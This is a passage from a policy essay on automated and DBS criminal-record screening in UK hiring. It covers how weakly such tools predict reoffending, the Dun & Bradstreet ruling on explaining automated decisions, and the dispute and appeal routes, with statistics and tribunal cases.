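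A tool is also less useful to an employer when reoffending is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants with old convictions will be reconvicted within a year, and a tool about as good as the best in the table flags 30% of the other 980. It would catch around 11 of the 20 and miss nine. It would also flag 294 people who will not be reconvicted that year, more than 96% of all the applicants it flags.

More capable AI cannot predict reoffending much more accurately from an age and a list of dates. It might do better with other evidence, such as references and completed training, which are useful signs of low risk according to RAND. A manager can also get this evidence by talking to the applicant.

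In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) describe a model built for job candidates, which is the closest work to employers' needs. They used records from seven states between 1992 and 2021 to estimate how the risk of reoffending changes over time for people with different histories. The model predicted better than some existing screening methods, but they still found problems with its fairness and practical use. An earlier RAND model also had a fairness problem, since a tool trained on convictions will reproduce any racial bias in who gets convicted.

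### Predicting the wrong thing

Arrests and convictions are a poor measure of the harm an employer fears. A care home may worry about theft from residents, but most of these studies also count a conviction for a pub fight as reoffending. The police may never learn of a carer who steals from someone with dementia. Even a perfect prediction of conviction would therefore give the home only a rough estimate of the danger to residents. In 2008, Bushway asked the EEOC why employment decisions should rely on recidivism at all.

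According to Pyle (2026), in *Negligent Hiring*, negligent-hiring liability is the most common reason employers give for avoiding people with criminal records. Pyle finds that this liability leads to additional crime. If being refused work makes people more likely to reoffend, employers who refuse them contribute to the reoffending rates they cite as justification.

Employers also never see how the people they refused would have behaved. If a care home hired five people with convictions and all did well, the manager may have picked the five best. If the home has hired none, it has no evidence from its own staff about whether its rule works, and software trained on its past decisions would learn to predict whom managers reject rather than who is dangerous.

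A few studies have observed people with records at work. Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader, in *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (2018), followed recruits to the US military, which admits some people with felony-level records after an individual review. Recruits with such records were no more likely than others to leave because of poor performance, and they were promoted faster. The review had presumably screened out the riskiest applicants, so the result supports careful selection more than it supports hiring everyone with a record.

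In *Criminal Background and Job Performance* (2018), Dylan Minor, Nicola Persico and Deborah Weiss found more mixed results among call-centre workers. Employees with records tended to stay longer, which saves an employer money, but those in sales were more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct. Neither study covered care work. To learn whether a theft committed nine years ago predicts stealing from residents, care employers would have to hire some of the applicants they now refuse, supervise them properly and record what happens.

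## Can a person undo a wrong decision afterwards?

The UK lets software refuse people on the understanding that they can challenge the refusal, so its approach depends on those challenges working. A wrongly refused applicant has to find out that software made the decision, learn why, reach someone with the power to change it, and get it reversed before the employer or landlord chooses someone else. If 70% of the people who reached each step completed it, only 24% would complete all four.

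UK law does not require employers to report how many people use the four safeguards, and nobody seems to have published how many applicants have challenged an automated refusal since February 2026 or how many succeeded.

### Finding out that software decided

*Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's report on its study of recruitment tools, concluded that employers must tell candidates more about automation, including any decisions that software makes alone. It also concluded that many of these decisions need a wider range of safeguards than employers seemed to have in place.

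*UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) links the missing safeguards to employers not recognising that their software was making decisions. Rejected candidates presumably got an ordinary rejection email and so had no reason to ask for a human review.

The ICO finished gathering evidence just before the new law took effect, and some employers may have improved since. But the old law already gave people a right to human intervention in most of the automated decisions it allowed, so employers had several years to adapt.

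People are more likely to learn of a decision when someone has to write to them about it. The DBS posts certificates to applicants and writes to people it intends to bar, and American employers must send applicants a pre-adverse action notice. Applicants know least when the employer runs its own software and believes that a manager is making the decisions.

### An explanation the applicant can use

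Knowing that software made a decision doesn't help a person much unless they also know the reason. The leading European case on giving reasons is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), about the woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract.

Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested she had very good credit, although the phone company had refused her because her credit was not good enough. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she had not received meaningful information about the logic of the decision. Vienna's city council was supposed to enforce that ruling but decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had told her nothing more.

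She went back to court, where an expert proposed giving her the formula, the data about her, the value the company had assigned to each item, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead required the company to give the account of procedure and principles described earlier, in terms the person can understand. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision or give their side without understanding the reasons for it. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

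A formula or a detailed account of every step fails this test because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result, which is easier to use.

That kind of explanation would work well for the care home's points table. The home could tell our applicant that a good reference from another care employer would have changed the result, and the applicant would then know what to send. The whole table would be less useful to someone who didn't know which line had counted against them.

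Telling an applicant "You would have passed without the robbery conviction" would be true but of little help after a false match, because the applicant needs to see the record to show that it belongs to someone else. The Court treated the right to see one's data and check that it is correct as a separate right under the same article of the GDPR. A person refused by software may therefore need to ask for both the data and the reasoning.

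Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if giving it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that a country may not decide this in advance for all cases. A regulator or court has to decide in each case how much the person may see.

This is a reasonable compromise, since competitors don't get the formula and the company can't withhold everything. But the process is slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first found in the woman's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. An employer is unlikely to keep a job open that long. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, though they may take it into account.

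### Correcting a record before the job goes

An applicant who finds a mistake on a Standard or Enhanced DBS certificate has three months from the certificate's date to report it, according to the government's page *Report a problem about a criminal record check or barring decision*. The DBS works with the police to decide the dispute, and the police may ask for fingerprints.

If the police do not accept that there is a mistake, the dispute can go to the Independent Monitor, an official outside the DBS. The Monitor considers only whether information is irrelevant to the job or should not be on the certificate. The applicant's last resort after that is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Monitor reported that no judicial review involving the Monitor reached an outcome in court during the 2024 reporting period.

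The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) publishes quarterly figures on disputes in *DBS dataset 1*. An older series, *DBS upheld and not upheld dispute volumes 2008 to 2013*, separated successful disputes from unsuccessful ones, but the DBS has withdrawn it as outdated. In Lancashire Business View's *Reducing disputes on Criminal Record Check certificates* (2014), one screening firm counted 3,657 disputes against 1,233,367 applications in four months, or about 0.3%. The firm blamed many of them on illegible handwriting and typing errors, though fewer people now apply on paper.

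Dispute rates cannot show how many people lost a job while they waited for a correction. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *Decision Report 201604017* describes a Scottish man who did. Disclosure Scotland, the Scottish equivalent of the DBS, had issued a certificate that showed someone else's conviction. It apologised and corrected the certificate, but by then he had lost his job because of the mistake and was struggling to find another. The ombudsman rejected his complaint because staff had checked his details properly against the police computer.

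American applicants have a similar problem with time. A screening firm usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute, which can extend to 45 if the applicant sends relevant information during that period. The firm must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. But if the employer waits only the usual five business days, someone who disputes a report on the day it arrives can lose the job about three weeks before the firm has to answer.

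The FCRA does not require the employer to keep the job open during a dispute, and the employer cannot correct the report. The background check firm can correct it and, if the applicant asks, must send the correction to employers that received the report in the past two years. Those employers don't have to reconsider the applicant.

Employers could avoid much of this harm by pausing the decision whenever an applicant denies that a record is theirs. A court document or fingerprints will often settle whose record it is sooner than a full investigation would.

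### Appealing against a bar

A barred person has more to lose and a more formal way to challenge the decision. With the Upper Tribunal's permission, they can appeal to it over mistakes of law or fact, unless the bar was automatic and they had no right to make representations.

The tribunal can hear witnesses and consider evidence the DBS never saw, and it can conclude that an event probably did not happen as the DBS thought. It also judges for itself whether a bar interferes disproportionately with the person's rights, while giving weight to the DBS's view. It cannot decide afresh whether a bar is "appropriate", because Parliament left that to the DBS.

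In *SM v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), the Upper Tribunal acknowledged that two DBS decision-makers could lawfully reach opposite conclusions on the same facts. A person may therefore be on a barred list partly because of who handled their file, and have no mistake to appeal against.

If the tribunal finds no mistake, it must confirm the bar. If it finds one, it normally returns the case to the DBS. It can order the DBS to remove the person from the barred list only if no other outcome would be lawful.

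Two Upper Tribunal decisions from early 2026 show what counts as a mistake. In *SB v The Disclosure and Barring Service*, the DBS had wrongly found that a woman asked a vulnerable adult for money and had continuing financial problems. It had also made a finding without giving her a chance to answer it. But in *KCN v Disclosure and Barring Service*, the DBS was entitled to find allegations of rape and assault proved, even though a criminal court had acquitted the man.

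The Disclosure and Barring Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* breaks down how appeals ended:

| Outcome | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| The bar stayed in place | 236 | 152 |
| The DBS removed the person after new information emerged | 75 | 70 |
| The DBS removed the person because it could not defend its decision | 47 | 26 |
| The person came off a list after a full hearing | 16 | 12 |
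| Total | 374 | 260 |

In 2025–26, 108 of the 260 appeals (42%) led to the person's removal from a barred list. Only 12 of those people needed a full hearing, so appeals seem to work mainly by making the DBS look at the case again. The 42% is not an error rate for all DBS bars, because people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, and 70 cases involved new information that may have arisen after a decision that was right at the time.

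The DBS had 315 appeals open at the end of March 2026. At the rate it closed appeals that year, the DBS would need more than 14 months to clear them, even if it received no new ones.

#### A letter that arrived a day late

SM was a live-in carer in her sixties who had worked in care for more than 18 years. CCTV showed her shouting at a disabled woman and pushing a door into her wheelchair. In June 2021 the DBS wrote to SM's home that it intended to bar her, and gave her until 4 August to respond. She was living at a client's house and did not see the letter until 30 July.

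She telephoned that day to ask for more time, and someone at the DBS told her it could not extend the deadline. She then asked in writing, but her letter arrived on 5 August. The DBS refused, barred her later that month, and in September refused to consider late representations, saying she had already had her opportunity.

The Upper Tribunal allowed her appeal in March 2025 because the DBS had the power to extend the deadline and had failed to consider using it. The judges also found it hard to imagine a case in which the DBS should refuse late representations after imposing a bar. By then the person is on the list and cannot lawfully do the work, so considering their representations puts nobody at risk. The ruling should also help people with an automatic bar who had a right to respond but missed the eight-week limit.

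SM won her case about three and a half years after the DBS barred her, but she stayed on both lists. The judges returned the case to the DBS and expected it to make a new decision within a month of receiving her representations. They thought the existing bar was proportionate on the evidence available when the DBS made it, so the DBS could lawfully bar her again.

She also told them things that might change the DBS's mind without proving any mistake. For example, she accepted that her behaviour was wrong and explained that someone had called her back from a break when another carer should have been helping. An appeal has little room for such explanations, so it cannot replace a hearing before the decision. Judge Stout had also said earlier in the case that once the DBS has barred someone, it has a decision to defend, which makes it harder to consider the case with an open mind.

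#### The wrong template

The DBS automatically barred a man known as XY in 2015, after his convictions for rape and assault against a former partner. He became eligible to ask for a review in August 2024. The DBS may allow one only if it thinks his circumstances have changed enough to justify it. If it refuses, he cannot appeal and would have to seek judicial review. He may also have to wait up to ten more years before applying again. However, anyone can ask for a different kind of review at any time because of new information, a change in circumstances or a DBS error.

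In December 2024 the DBS told XY that it had reviewed his case, that he would stay on both lists and that he could appeal. But in the same letter it said he had not shown enough change to justify a review. When he appealed, the DBS said it had used the wrong template and asked the tribunal to throw the case out.

The Upper Tribunal judge in *XY v DBS* (2026) refused in April 2026. She held that the decision with legal effect was the one the DBS had sent to XY, regardless of its internal records. XY could therefore ask for permission to appeal, which he could not have done if the DBS had used the correct template, but the tribunal still had to decide whether to grant it.

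The DBS had also criticised XY for offering only his own word as evidence of good conduct at work. He replied in his appeal that he had been unemployed since the bar, although he had earlier told the DBS that he had no problems in his workplace. Whether or not he had been working, a bar makes it harder for people to build the kind of record that might persuade the DBS to lift it.

The judge also set a lower threshold for a review than the "considerable" change the DBS had asked for. In her view, the DBS should allow a review if the change is more than trivial and could rationally affect whether the person should stay on the list.

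### What one person's challenge does for others

Supporters of a right to challenge can reply that a case like SM's mostly helps other people. The ruling on late representations covers everyone who misses the deadline. The nurses who went to court in 2010 got Parliament to change the barring process. The DBS also passes on what it learns from appeals, and sent staff 36 important judgments in 2023–24, according to its *DBS annual quality account* (2024).

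Appeals may also correct for a bias in the DBS's own checks. The quality account lists recurring faults found in those checks, including playing down harm and "over empathy with the referred individual". Staff who hear mostly about excessive leniency could become too severe, and successful appeals give them examples of decisions that were too harsh.

This reply is even stronger for software, because one complaint about a false match can lead the vendor to fix the matching rule for every client.

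A vendor can delete the one false match without changing the rule that produced it, which is cheaper and satisfies the person who complained. Other people benefit only if someone traces the complaint to its cause.

Complaints also miss wrongful clearances, which can be most of the errors. In 2023–24 a DBS team checked 529,210 pieces of work before certificates went out and found 6,826 errors. Uncorrected, 6,292 would have led to a blank certificate that should have shown something, and 534 to a certificate with incorrect information. The DBS corrected them all in time. If it had relied on applicants to report mistakes, it would probably have heard about fewer than 8% of them.

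An organisation that upholds a challenge should search its past decisions for the same fault and contact the other people it affected. An applicant who never knew that software had refused them may have no way to get the decision corrected except through somebody else's complaint.
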